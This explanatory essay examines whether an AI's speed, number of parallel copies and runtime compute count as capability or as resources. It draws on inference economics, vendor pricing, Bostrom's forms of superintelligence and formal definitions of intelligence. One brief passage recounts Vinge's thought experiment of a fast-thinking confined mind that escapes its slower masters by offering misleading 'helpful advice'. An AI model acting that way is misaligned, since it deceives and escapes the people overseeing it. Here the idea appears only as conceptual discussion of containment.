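# Speed, number of copies and runtime compute: part of an AI system's capability, or resources it is given?

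## What speed, copies and runtime compute are, and how they trade off

An operator can run the same trained AI model faster, in more copies at once, or for longer on each problem. Any of these may let the system achieve more without changing the model. One can describe the gain as part of the system's capability, meaning what it can do, or as the effect of resources someone supplied, much as a research group gets more done after its funding doubles. The choice affects how to interpret a test score and which changes a safety rule should cover.

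The difficulty arises in ordinary testing. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave leading language models hard tasks in mathematics, medicine, software engineering and cybersecurity, and let each attempt run far longer than testers usually do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a usual limit is 64,000 tokens per question. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads or writes, roughly three quarters of an English word.) They allowed 5 million, and scores kept rising well past the usual limit. A model that needs two million tokens to reach the right answer would fail the question under the usual limit but pass it under the higher one. Part of the gain comes from a second rule change, which let models submit again after a wrong answer and,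 in half the runs, learn whether each answer was right.

McFadyen and colleagues describe the result in two ways that are not quite consistent. They warn that a low score may reflect the test setup "rather than the model's underlying capability", which implies that capability is fixed and that too small a compute budget can keep a test from showing it. They also recommend reporting capability as a function of runtime compute, which implies that a model has no single, fixed level of capability.

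### The model and the work of running it

A model here means a trained network, defined by its weights, which are the numbers set during training. A model often has hundreds of billions of weights. Training compute is the computation used to set them, and the developer pays for it once.

Running the model takes computation separate from training. The network takes in a text, computes one more token, adds it to the text and starts again. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts about two arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so a model with 70 billion weights needs some 140 billion operations to produce one token, or about three quarters of a word. Runtime compute, also called inference compute or test-time compute, is the total computation used to run the model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compared training to sending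 an employee through school and university, and runtime compute to giving that employee 100 minutes for a report instead of 10. The report gets better, but the extra minutes cost money on every report.

"More compute" at runtime can mean several things, and people often run them together:

- **Speed** is how many tokens one instance produces per second. An instance, or copy, is one running process of a model.
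- **The number of instances** is how many such processes run at once from the same weights.
- **The budget** is the amount of runtime compute, tokens, money or time allowed for a task.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom built two of his three forms of superintelligence on the first two of these, speed and numbers.

### One pool of hardware

Speed, copies and token budgets all draw on the same chips. Suppose a fleet produces 1,000,000 tokens a second. Its operator can divide that output among 20,000 instances at 50 tokens a second each or, if no throughput is lost, among 2,000 instances at 500. The time to finish one task is the number of tokens it needs divided by the speed of an instance. The number of tasks the fleet finishes per hour is its hourly output divided by the tokens per task.

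| Instances | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per task | Time for one task | Tasks finished per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50 | 10 million | 56 hours | 360 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 10 million | 5.6 hours | 360 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 100 million | 23 days | 36 |

The first two rows complete work at the same rate, so a firm with a long queue of unrelated jobs would have little reason to prefer one over the other. Somebody waiting on a single result, however, gets it the same afternoon with the faster setting instead of on the third day. The last row keeps the slow setting and uses ten times as many tokens on each task. The extra tokens may improve the answers, but the fleet completes only a tenth as many tasks in the same time.

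Copies can sometimes stand in for speed. If a 10-million-token task splits into ten independent pieces, ten slow instances also finish it in 5.6 hours. Parallel compute is work that instances can do side by side. Serial compute is work in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra copies don't shorten it. The table treats each task as entirely serial and excludes time spent waiting for a program to run or a web page to load, which a faster instance would not shorten.

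### Why real hardware charges extra for speed

The second row overstates the speed gained by running fewer copies. It shows ten copies replaced by one copy running ten times as fast, but on actual chips the speedup would be less than tenfold.

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. It can read the weights once and use them for many users' requests together, which engineers call batching. In Erdil's simplest case, with one chip and short texts, the time per token is whichever of the two jobs takes longer:

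$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of weights, *p* the bytes each one occupies, *B* the rate at which the chip reads memory, *C* its arithmetic operations per second, and *b* the batch size, the number of requests it handles together. For example, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 8 billion weights at two bytes each. To generate one token for one request, Nvidia's H100 chip at its rated performance takes about 5 milliseconds to read the weights and about 16 microseconds to do the arithmetic. A request running alone therefore gets about 200 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. With 300 requests in the batch, each still gets about 200 tokens a second, so the chip's total output is 300 times higher, at about 60,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point arithmetic limits the speed,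 so adding requests slows each one down without raising the total.

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, derived the same figure of about 300 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Reiner Pope*. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which raises the break-even point. For DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, Pope multiplies the figure by eight and gets a batch of two thousand or more separate conversations. In his example, a new batch starts every 20 milliseconds, whether or not it is full. Each conversation then gets 50 tokens a second and the whole system produces about 100,000, so ten such systems would make up the fleet in the table's first row. Pope says that serving users one at a time can be a thousand times worse economically.

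Batching slows each user's output somewhat even below the break-even point. Each request has its own context, the text so far, and the chip has to re-read a stored version of it for every new token. A larger batch means more of this reading at each step, so each token takes longer.

Running a model faster than one chip can read its weights usually means splitting the weights across several chips. Those chips then have to exchange partial results (four times per layer, in Erdil's account), and each exchange takes longer as the number of chips grows. For Llama 3 70B, his simplified formula gives about 150 tokens a second on 8 chips, 234 on 26, and only about 160 on 100. So each model has a top speed on given hardware, and adding more of the same chips can't raise it.

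Network traffic also grows with the batch, so the fastest setups tend to use small batches, which makes them very wasteful. In Erdil's fuller calculation, Llama 3.1 405B reaches at most 122 tokens a second, with 48 chips devoted to a single request. A provider balancing speed against cost would put the model on 8 chips and serve 58 requests at 61 tokens a second each. The same 48 chips can therefore run one instance at 122 tokens a second or, in six groups of 8, roughly 350 instances at half that speed. At the $2 per chip-hour that Erdil assumes, a million tokens cost $1.31 in the economical setup and about $220 in the fastest one. Hardly anyone would pay for the fastest setup, but the comparison shows that cost per token rises faster than speed.

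These are calculations, though even the simplified formula came within a factor of two of the speeds offered in 2024 by the fastest providers using Nvidia chips. Direct measurements are consistent with the calculations. *WiNGPT*, a study summarised in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), found that costs fell by a factor of 2.6 when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48.

Engineers can also shift the whole tradeoff curve. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, accepting or replacing them by a rule that leaves the large model's output statistically unchanged. Erdil estimates that this can halve the time per token at the same cost. The operator gets more speed without running fewer copies, and the large model's weights don't change.

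### Speed and effort as products

Companies now sell speed separately from the model. The price list in OpenAI's *Flagship models* has GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, at a range of rates in late 2026:

| Service | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Background, within 8 hours | $4.80 | $24 |
| Standard | $8 | $40 |
| Fast | $16 | $80 |
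| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | $24 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $48 | $240 |

Fast processing runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode* guide. The top tier, Ultrafast mode, began on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times standard, on special hardware from the chip maker Cerebras. That implies a standard speed of a little over 50 tokens a second, close to the speed of Pope's train. OpenAI opened the preview to a small group of customers and made wider access depend on available capacity.

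Anthropic also sells a fast mode, and its price has fallen relative to the standard rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that when fast mode launched for Claude Opus 4.6, customers paid six times the standard rate for 2.5 times the speed. According to claudefa.st, an independent guide, fast mode fell to twice the standard rate with Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and has stayed there for Opus 5.5, which costs $8 and $40 per million tokens in fast mode. Such a large drop within months suggests that these premiums reflect commercial choices as well as the physics of memory and networks, so they are a poor guide to how many copies an operator gives up for speed.

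Effort settings change how many tokens a model uses on a request. At higher effort, the model reasons at greater length, reads more files and makes more checks, so the customer pays for more tokens at the same rate. Buying speed instead raises the price per token without adding tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five effort levels, from low to max, and Anthropic offers five on its current models. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains to Anthropic's customers that choosing a model means choosing a fixed set of weights, and with them an overall range of capability, while effort governs how much work Claude does on the request.

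Anthropic treats speed as a matter of service and effort as a matter of capability, although the weights are identical throughout and both settings use the same chips. According to its *Fast mode* guide, fast mode brings "no change to intelligence or capabilities". Its *Effort* guide describes the top level as "absolute maximum capability" and warns of some loss of capability at the bottom. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) also presented the effort setting as a way to balance cost against capability. One argument for the distinction is that, given unlimited time, a slow instance can write whatever a fast one can, whereas an instance that stops early may never reach the answer. This argument is weaker when there is a deadline. An instance that needs two hours for a job due in one has failed at it, and fast mode, at 2.5 times the speed, could have finished in about 48 minutes.

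### Capability, resource and affordance

We can provisionally define a capability as what a system can do, though how far that depends on a stated budget is the matter in dispute. A resource is something the system uses up or occupies that could have gone to another use. Chips are a clear example, since an hour of chip time used on one task is unavailable for another. An affordance is an available means or opportunity for affecting the world, such as internet access or permission to spend money. When a system tries to break into a server, its knowledge of how to do so is a capability in most people's usage, the ten million tokens it uses are a resource, and its network connection to the server is an affordance. Speed is harder to classify because it belongs to a particular running instance but depends on hardware that somebody has to provide and that other instances then can't use.

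The classification matters in practice because a safety limit based on capability may miss a change in resources. Suppose a developer tests a new model at one million tokens per task, finds that it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, and chooses safeguards on that basis. A year later, chips are cheaper and a customer runs the same weights at fifty million tokens per task. If "capability" means the original score, nothing has changed and no rule requires a new test, even if the attack now succeeds. If it means performance across the budgets that users could plausibly afford, the original test was incomplete from the start.

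## Bostrom's speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates speed and the number of minds from other intellectual advantages. He calls an intellect superintelligent if it greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains. Because this definition concerns only performance, an ordinary mind could meet it by running on fast enough hardware, and so could a large enough group of ordinary minds. In the third chapter he therefore divides superintelligence into three forms, according to where the advantage comes from.

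### The three forms

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The physical world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. Bostrom pictures it watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, though a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which would seem like about an hour and a quarter at 10,000 times human speed. Because physical events would seem so slow, fast minds would prefer digital work. Those that had to talk often would want to be in the same building, because at a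 millionfold speedup a signal crossing the globe would seem to take as long as a jet flight does to a passenger now.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many general domains vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Firms and academic communities are weaker forms of the same kind of collective intelligence. As an example of collective superintelligence, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a genius of Newton's or Einstein's rank, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Because he defines superintelligence relative to the present, a 50% rise in the real world's population would fall far short. He thinks modern humanity might come close to qualifying by the standards of the Pleistocene, when there were at most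 a thousandth as many people.

In an endnote, Bostrom distinguishes having many minds from having many processors. One emulation spread over a huge parallel computer is a single fast mind, so he classes it as speed superintelligence and reserves the collective form for systems made of separate agents.

A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". No one has observed one, so Bostrom explains the idea using cases at or below the human level. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do. Ants live in large, orderly societies, and human instructors have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively. None of these animals has complex structured language, and all are very poor at long-term planning. Slow thinking and small numbers can't fully explain the gap between them and humans, and Bostrom attributes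 much of it to specific features of the human brain's architecture.

He also points to people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise simple tunes although they function normally in most other respects. They lack some specialised neural machinery, and their general intelligence doesn't make up for it. Bostrom infers that there may be talents no human has that another system could have with no more computing power than a brain. Both cases are good evidence that architecture matters up to the human level. They don't establish whether a better architecture could take a system far above that level, and he admits that we have no experience to go on.

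### What each form does best

Bostrom calls the problems a system can solve as it stands its *direct reach*. He doubts that speed, collective and quality superintelligence have a definite ranking by direct reach, since much depends on how fast the speed superintelligence is and how much better the quality superintelligence is. Other things equal, a speed superintelligence does better on tasks with a long series of steps that must be done in order, while a collective one does better on tasks that split into parts or need many perspectives and skills. Building a space shuttle suits a collective because different engineers can work on different components.

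Bostrom ranks quality superintelligence highest "in some vague sense". A single genius can write *In Search of Lost Time*, but he doubts that an office building full of hacks could produce its equal. The problems he has in mind have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that can be verified separately, so a group can't divide the work. He allows that a speed superintelligence might solve some of them.

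Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, compared the collective form with speed. She observed that a collective needs a task it can divide and has to spend effort on communication among its members. A comparable fast mind may match it at everything except diversity. For example, one researcher who thinks a thousand times faster than each of a thousand others can take the parts of a project one after another, sends no messages and already knows what she decided about the earlier parts. But she doesn't have a thousand different educations, and if she has a blind spot, it affects every part.

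AI copies also have little diversity, since instances of one model differ only through their instructions, their tools, what they have read so far and chance. An operator may still have reason to prefer many slow instances to a few fast ones, because "comparable" in Grace's comparison leaves out the cost of speed. In Erdil's 48-chip example, running many instances produces roughly 170 times as many tokens in total as running one at top speed. A collective can therefore be the better choice even if it is a worse way to organise a given amount of thinking, because the same money buys much more thinking.

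### Indirect reach

Bostrom also argues that the three forms have the same *indirect reach*, meaning what a system could eventually do after building other systems. His reason is that any form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the other two.

The logic is simple once we grant the building. Write *R(X)* for everything within the indirect reach of a system *X*. If *X* can build *Y*, then *X* can get done whatever *Y* can:

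$$R(Y) \subseteq R(X)$$

If *Y* can also build *X*, each set includes the other, so the two are equal. The argument works only if each form has enough ability and time to build the others and no one stops it. The argument also credits the builder with whatever the new system does, which is fair only if the builder can get that system to do what the builder wants.

A qualitatively superior AI could gain speed or numbers by running on faster hardware or more of it. Going from speed to quality is harder, because somebody has to discover a better way of thinking. Bostrom gives a general reason for optimism, which a blogger copied out in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016). Blind evolution has produced human-level intelligence at least once, so he argues that a search guided by an intelligent programmer should do it far more efficiently.

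He estimates in the same collection that simulating a billion years of blind nervous-system evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶. A mind whose only advantage was speed would have to obtain hardware that powerful or find a better method. Evolution has also produced nothing above the human level, so it gives no direct evidence that anyone can build something more intelligent.

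A fast mind has more time to think, but chip factories and physical experiments still run at their ordinary pace. Bostrom also notes that a human-like mind might go mad or fall into a rut over thousands of subjective years. If it has a limited number of neurons, it eventually has to forget one thing for each new thing it learns. Such a mind can't finish a project that needs more knowledge than it can hold, however long it runs, unless it can keep good notes or enlarge its memory. Bostrom considers present-day humanity to have the same reach as the three forms of superintelligence, on the assumption that we will eventually create one of them, but adds that any of the three could build the others sooner than we could build the first one.

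Freedom from interference is a large assumption, as humanity's own case shows. Bostrom argues that a civilisation with no more than today's abilities could plot a reliable course to its full long-term potential if it were a wise singleton. In *Superintelligence 8*, a post for the reading group, Grace explains that "wise" means patient and savvy about existential risks, and that a singleton is internally coordinated and has no opponents. Bostrom concedes, in a passage quoted in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence*, that humanity is currently neither wise nor a singleton. An AI system on rented chips isn't a singleton either. Its operator can switch it off, other users compete for the same hardware, and the owner may refuse to pay for a successor. Grace also notes that the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly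 large gain in power.

Indirect reach is of little use to anyone testing an AI system because it leaves out deadlines, hardware and opposition, and so rates twenty-first-century humanity as equal to every kind of superintelligence. Direct reach is closer to what a tester measures, but Bostrom doesn't specify how much time or hardware a system may use before its reach stops counting as direct.

### Vinge's dog

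Doubts about whether speed can lead to quality are older than Bostrom's book. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that people couldn't safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every half-minute of the masters' time, and over some years could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

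Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called this kind of fast thinking *weak superhumanity*. He argued that *strong superhumanity* would take more than speed, using a dog as his example: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that we might see something different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it at high speed.

The example is persuasive because speeding up a mind only makes it take the same steps of thought sooner. Let *p(n)* be the chance that a given mind solves a given problem within *n* steps. If the mind takes *r* steps a second, its chance of success within *t* seconds is *p(rt)*. Raising *r* lets it take more steps in that time but doesn't change the function *p*. If *p(n)* approaches 1 as *n* grows, a fast enough mind will almost certainly solve the problem in the time available. If *p(n)* levels off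 below 1, no speedup can raise the chance of success above that level, which is presumably zero for a dog attempting a geometry proof.

Vinge's example of a sped-up dog makes a strong case that speed doesn't always add up to quality, but it is much weaker evidence for a level above ours that a sped-up human could never reach. A dog can't write anything down or study what earlier dogs worked out, so it would waste most of a thousand extra years. People can do both, which may be why they keep making progress when given more time.

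Shanahan (2012, *Journal of Consciousness Studies*) makes a similar distinction by defining AI+ as artificial intelligence that nobody could get simply by making a human-level system "faster, larger (in any relevant sense), or more numerous". However, there is a serious argument that nothing fits this definition.

### The argument from universality

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a fixed table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can compute anything that is computable. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time can follow the same rules. So if a quality superintelligence is a program running on a computer, a person could work through the program by hand and get the same answers. On this view, the better mind's only advantages over an ordinary one are speed and memory. In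 an endnote, Bostrom accepts the formal point that all three forms of superintelligence, and an average human being, are computationally equivalent.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in passages that open the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no amount of automation could make up for what we lack, the world is not fully explicable, a claim he regards as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

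Deutsch holds that people can do more than calculate. They are universal explainers, able to explain anything that has an explanation, and humans seem to have acquired this ability in a single jump. He guesses that every true AI would be a person in the same sense. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he extended the argument to missing faculties, saying that if someone lacked the part of the brain needed to feel love, an artificial device that sent the same signals could do its job. He concluded that humans and artificial general intelligence have the same range. Patel challenged what he had said about the memory and speed of human brains.

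The same answer would cover Bostrom's example of amusia, since a device could presumably supply the missing sense of melody. But Bostrom would count that as a gain in quality, because the device would add a way of processing information that the person didn't have, rather than only speeding them up or extending their memory. The two may disagree more about what to call the results of augmentation than about what it could achieve.

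### Running a better mind by hand

Critics of the universality argument reply that a person can carry out a program without understanding it. One commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that with endless time and paper he could probably compute a huge value of the fast-growing Ackermann function without understanding the result. Another cites John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. Gwern Branwen, in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years. He grants that it could perhaps come to understand human civilisation, but says the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant.

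This reply matters less if we judge a system by its answers. The person and the notebooks together produce them, and where the understanding is located makes no practical difference. Like any universal computer, they can run any program, but somebody has to write it first. Bostrom says that someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to implement a Turing machine but, for all practical purposes, could not independently develop general relativity. Branwen similarly wonders who set the ant up to use its notebooks well. In an AI system, most of the program is in the trained weights, so two models running on identical universal chips can differ enormously in what they can work out.

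Deutsch's stronger claim would close this gap, because a universal explainer could in time create the program for itself. That claim seems hard to test. As another commenter in the thread remarks, if there is something humans can't think of, then a human can't think of it, and the most we can do is notice that we are confused.

Even a person who has the program may need far too long to run it. Suppose someone executes a language model with 70 billion weights by hand, doing one arithmetic operation per second without sleep. At two operations per weight, a single token takes about 4,400 years. An answer that needs two million tokens takes nearly nine billion years, about twice the age of the Earth, and printing the weights at 500 numbers to a page takes 140 million pages. Branwen objects that arguments from Turing machines assume unbounded time and memory. No human has either, and for any being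 with limits, a large enough difference in time or memory determines which problems it ever solves.

The universality argument does count against one view of quality, that the better mind has an ingredient no amount of computation could replace, because computation can replace it given the right program. The remaining difference is efficiency. The better mind needs fewer steps and less memory to reach an answer, sometimes by a factor so large that the other mind will never reach it. Bostrom takes much the same view in an endnote, where he says that what matters is what systems can achieve with finite memory and in reasonable time.

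### Superintelligence for sale

In the next chapter, Bostrom asks how hard it would be to improve an AI once its software had reached the human level. More computers would run more instances, and faster computers would run each instance faster. He writes that the only difficulty is getting access to the computing power, and that in the short term doubling the funding doubles the number of computers. He thinks extra computing power might also raise quality, though less straightforwardly. In an endnote, he adds that the distinction between speed and quality is blurred for AI not modelled on the brain.

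On Bostrom's definitions, the owner of a human-level AI could in principle turn it into a speed or collective superintelligence by buying more hardware, without changing its weights. He treats the computers in that passage as something a project buys, yet he still calls the result superintelligence. Even his definition of quality superintelligence includes a minimum speed. Vinge mentions, as a far-fetched possibility, a human-equivalent machine on weak hardware that would be "literally slow". A much cleverer machine on similarly weak hardware, taking a century to reach each insight, would meet none of Bostrom's three definitions until it was given faster chips.

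Later writers have kept Bostrom's division. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, first describes minds that think at least tens of thousands of times faster than humans and can copy themselves, then turns to improvements in the quality of an AI's cognition. It presents all of these as advantages of the AI. The company running that AI would record the speed and the copies as spending on hardware. Bostrom's three definitions are compatible with both descriptions, because they classify the ways a system can be superior without specifying which are resources.

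## How definitions of intelligence treat resources

Bostrom's three forms leave open whether speed and copies belong to a system or to whoever pays for its hardware. A definition of intelligence takes a position on this even if it leaves resources out. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky (2008) picked out several definitions by AI researchers from the 71 that the AI researcher Shane Legg had collected. Legg's own, written with Marcus Hutter, is about achieving goals "in a wide range of environments" and doesn't mention resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's is about making the best use of limited resources, including time.

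Three test cases show how the definitions differ. The first is natural selection, which produced eyes and brains but took billions of years. The second is a hypothetical slow genius, who gives superb answers but only one a century. The third is a hypothetical plodder, a mediocre mind with an enormous computer that finds good answers by trying nearly everything.

### Ignoring resources: universal intelligence

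Legg and Hutter published a formula for intelligence in 2007. An agent, in their sense, is anything that receives observations and rewards from an environment and sends back actions. Its universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *π* is the agent, *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. *K(μ)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. An agent scores well by earning reward in many environments, especially simple ones.

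The formula has no term for computation. It represents the agent only as a rule for choosing an action after any given history, and the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. An agent that picks its chess moves in a millisecond gets the same score as one that takes a thousand years to pick the same moves.

AIXI, an ideal agent defined by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and plans with all of them at once. No computer can run it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, explains that programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computation. With brute-force methods, however, linear gains in intelligence require very rapidly growing amounts of computation.

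On this definition, extra runtime compute raises intelligence whenever it leads to better actions. But the score applies to the whole system that produces the actions, so the same weights run at one million tokens per task and at fifty million are two agents with two scores. The formula doesn't identify either as the model's true score. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method rather than with a trained model. On that view, even the weights are something an agent acquires as it learns.

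A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) points out a problem with leaving resources out. If a measure of problem-solving ignores time, resources and the number of options tried, the best method is usually to try everything.

### Dividing by resources: optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wanted a definition under which trying everything would look stupid. He started from how small a target a process can hit. Take all the possible outcomes, *N* of them, and count those that are at least as good, by the process's own preferences, as the one it achieved. If there are *G* of these, its optimization power in bits is

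$$\log_2 \frac{N}{G}$$

If about one in a million settings opens a safe, a process that opens it has exerted about 20 bits of optimization power, since 2²⁰ is about a million. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky says that nobody can calculate this figure exactly for most real problems, because doing so requires a full list of outcomes and a way of weighting them. He regards it as an ideal that rougher measures can approximate.

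One reader of that post objected that it was "not yet clear what distinguishes this from wealth and power", which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as raw bits in a single domain. "Cross-domain" excludes a program that plays only chess, however well, and "efficient" makes the definition depend on the resources used.

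Yudkowsky had explained the second condition in *Optimization*. A senior AI researcher had suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded Yudkowsky of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that lines of code should count as lines spent, not lines produced. He thought computing power should likewise count as a resource spent, so he proposed measuring optimization power and then "dividing by the resources used". By this measure, natural selection is stupid by human standards, even though it produced butterflies, which no engineer can yet build.

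This is one of the clearest statements of the view that runtime compute is a resource. But in the same post, Yudkowsky also argues for ignoring the distinction when discussing whether an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. For that question, he says, only raw optimization power matters, because a machine that kills people does the same harm whether or not it is efficient.

The division gives strange results, because a system left to run for longer can achieve more but score lower. A search that tries options at random reaches about log₂ *n* bits after *n* tries, so it gets about 20 bits with a million tries and 40 with a trillion. The method is the same in both cases, but the bits per try fall by a factor of 500,000.

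### Hanson's reply: output as a function of inputs

The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by resources "makes little sense". He proposed a production function, the economist's tool for describing how a system's output on a task depends on its various inputs and features. For an AI system it might look like this:

$$y = f(c,\ t,\ m;\ a)$$

The output *y* depends on computation *c*, time *t*, the number of copies *m* and the features *a* of the mind itself. One can then ask how much *y* rises when one input increases slightly and the others stay the same. This separates the effects of speed, copies and budget, which a ratio would combine.

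Yudkowsky granted that his division was naive and gave a counterexample. One mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion arithmetic operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he says the second mind is probably better designed. A comparison with blind guessing strongly supports him. Guessing hits a 40-bit target after about 1.1 trillion tries on average, so if each try took one operation, the first mind could just be guessing. Guessing would take about 10²⁴ tries to hit an 80-bit target, which the second mind did with two trillion operations.

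Yudkowsky was less impressed by the remedy, pointing out that a rate of change also involves division, of the extra output by the extra resource. He worried more about what to put into the function, because ideas aren't interchangeable the way units of computing power are. A second copy of a file adds almost nothing to the first, and someone who draws on a thousand memories to write an essay hasn't used up a thousand units of anything. Economists get round this by using market prices, but Yudkowsky replied that this only leaves the valuation to hedge funds, which have to be intelligent for the prices to mean much.

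He also couldn't infer the values from a mind's choices. An observer who sees a mind give up two units of processing for one unit of memory can't tell whether memory is worth that much or the mind is bad at using it.

Some of these difficulties have shrunk since 2008, at least for language models. Tokens and chip-hours now have posted prices, so a tester can measure much of the input in dollars, and test scores give a rough measure of output. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discusses metrics of this kind in a note on model ability. Let *s(x)*, a production function with a single input, be the score a model reaches when the tester spends *x*. The tester can fix the spending and measure the score, or fix a target score and find the smallest spending that reaches it, if the model can reach it at all. Prices let the tester add the tokens and chip-hours together, but they don't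 determine which features of the arrangement count as its intelligence, a difficulty Hanson also raised.

Yudkowsky conceded that he might have to settle for a *partial ordering* of minds, based on superior performance with the same resources. Mind A ranks above mind B if it does at least as well at every level of resources and better at some. If each does better than the other at some level, neither ranks above the other. Suppose A solves 60% of a set of problems on a one-dollar budget and 65% on a hundred-dollar budget, while B solves 30% and 90%. We can then say which is more intelligent only for a given budget.

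Yudkowsky argued that human engineers, given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, would produce things overwhelmingly superior to biology. His argument ranks natural selection below human engineers when both have the same resources. As one commenter noticed, the two minds in his own example remain unranked, because nobody has said what either would do with the other's resources.

The partial ordering works better than the ratio or the price-based measures. It compares what each mind achieves with the same budget, which is what Yudkowsky wanted efficiency to capture, and the blind search is no longer ranked lower for running longer.

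### Fixing the machine: bounded optimality

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took another route in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They objected that perfect rationality, the usual ideal in AI theory, demands something no real machine can deliver. Their alternative fixes the hardware and grades only the program:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \underset{l \,\in\, L_M}{\arg\max}\ V(\text{Agent}(l, M),\ E,\ U)$$

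*M* is the machine, *L_M* the set of programs that can run on it, *E* the environment and *U* a utility function that ranks outcomes. *V* is the value that the agent, program *l* running on *M*, achieves in *E*. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would achieve more. The environments run in real time, so taking longer to compute can reduce the value achieved. For example, a program in a mail-sorting machine that takes too long to read an address misses the letter as it goes past on the belt.

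Speed and memory are therefore part of *M*. Faster chips may let the same program achieve more, but they don't make it a better program. A program that was the best choice for slow chips may even be a poor choice for fast ones.

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since it can depend on small details of the hardware. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has it if there is some constant *k* such that, on every sufficiently hard problem, the program on a machine *k* times faster does at least as well as the best program on the original machine:

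$$V^*(\text{Agent}(l, kM), E, U, n) \ \ge\ V^*(\text{Agent}(l_{\text{opt}}, M), E, U, n) \quad \text{for all } n > n_0$$

*V\** is the value in the worst case at difficulty *n*, and *n₀* is the difficulty beyond which the condition has to hold. A program that is always ten times slower than the best one passes, because its owner can make up the difference with faster hardware. A program whose slowdown doubles with each step in difficulty fails, because no single *k* works for every difficulty beyond *n₀*. The definition therefore treats any fixed multiple of speed as something the owner can buy, and requires the program to supply any speed beyond that.

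A language model's token budget does not fit neatly into either category of the scheme. The stopping point a model sets for its own reasoning is part of the program, because it is a choice about how to use the machine, while a 64,000-token cutoff imposed by an operator is part of the conditions.

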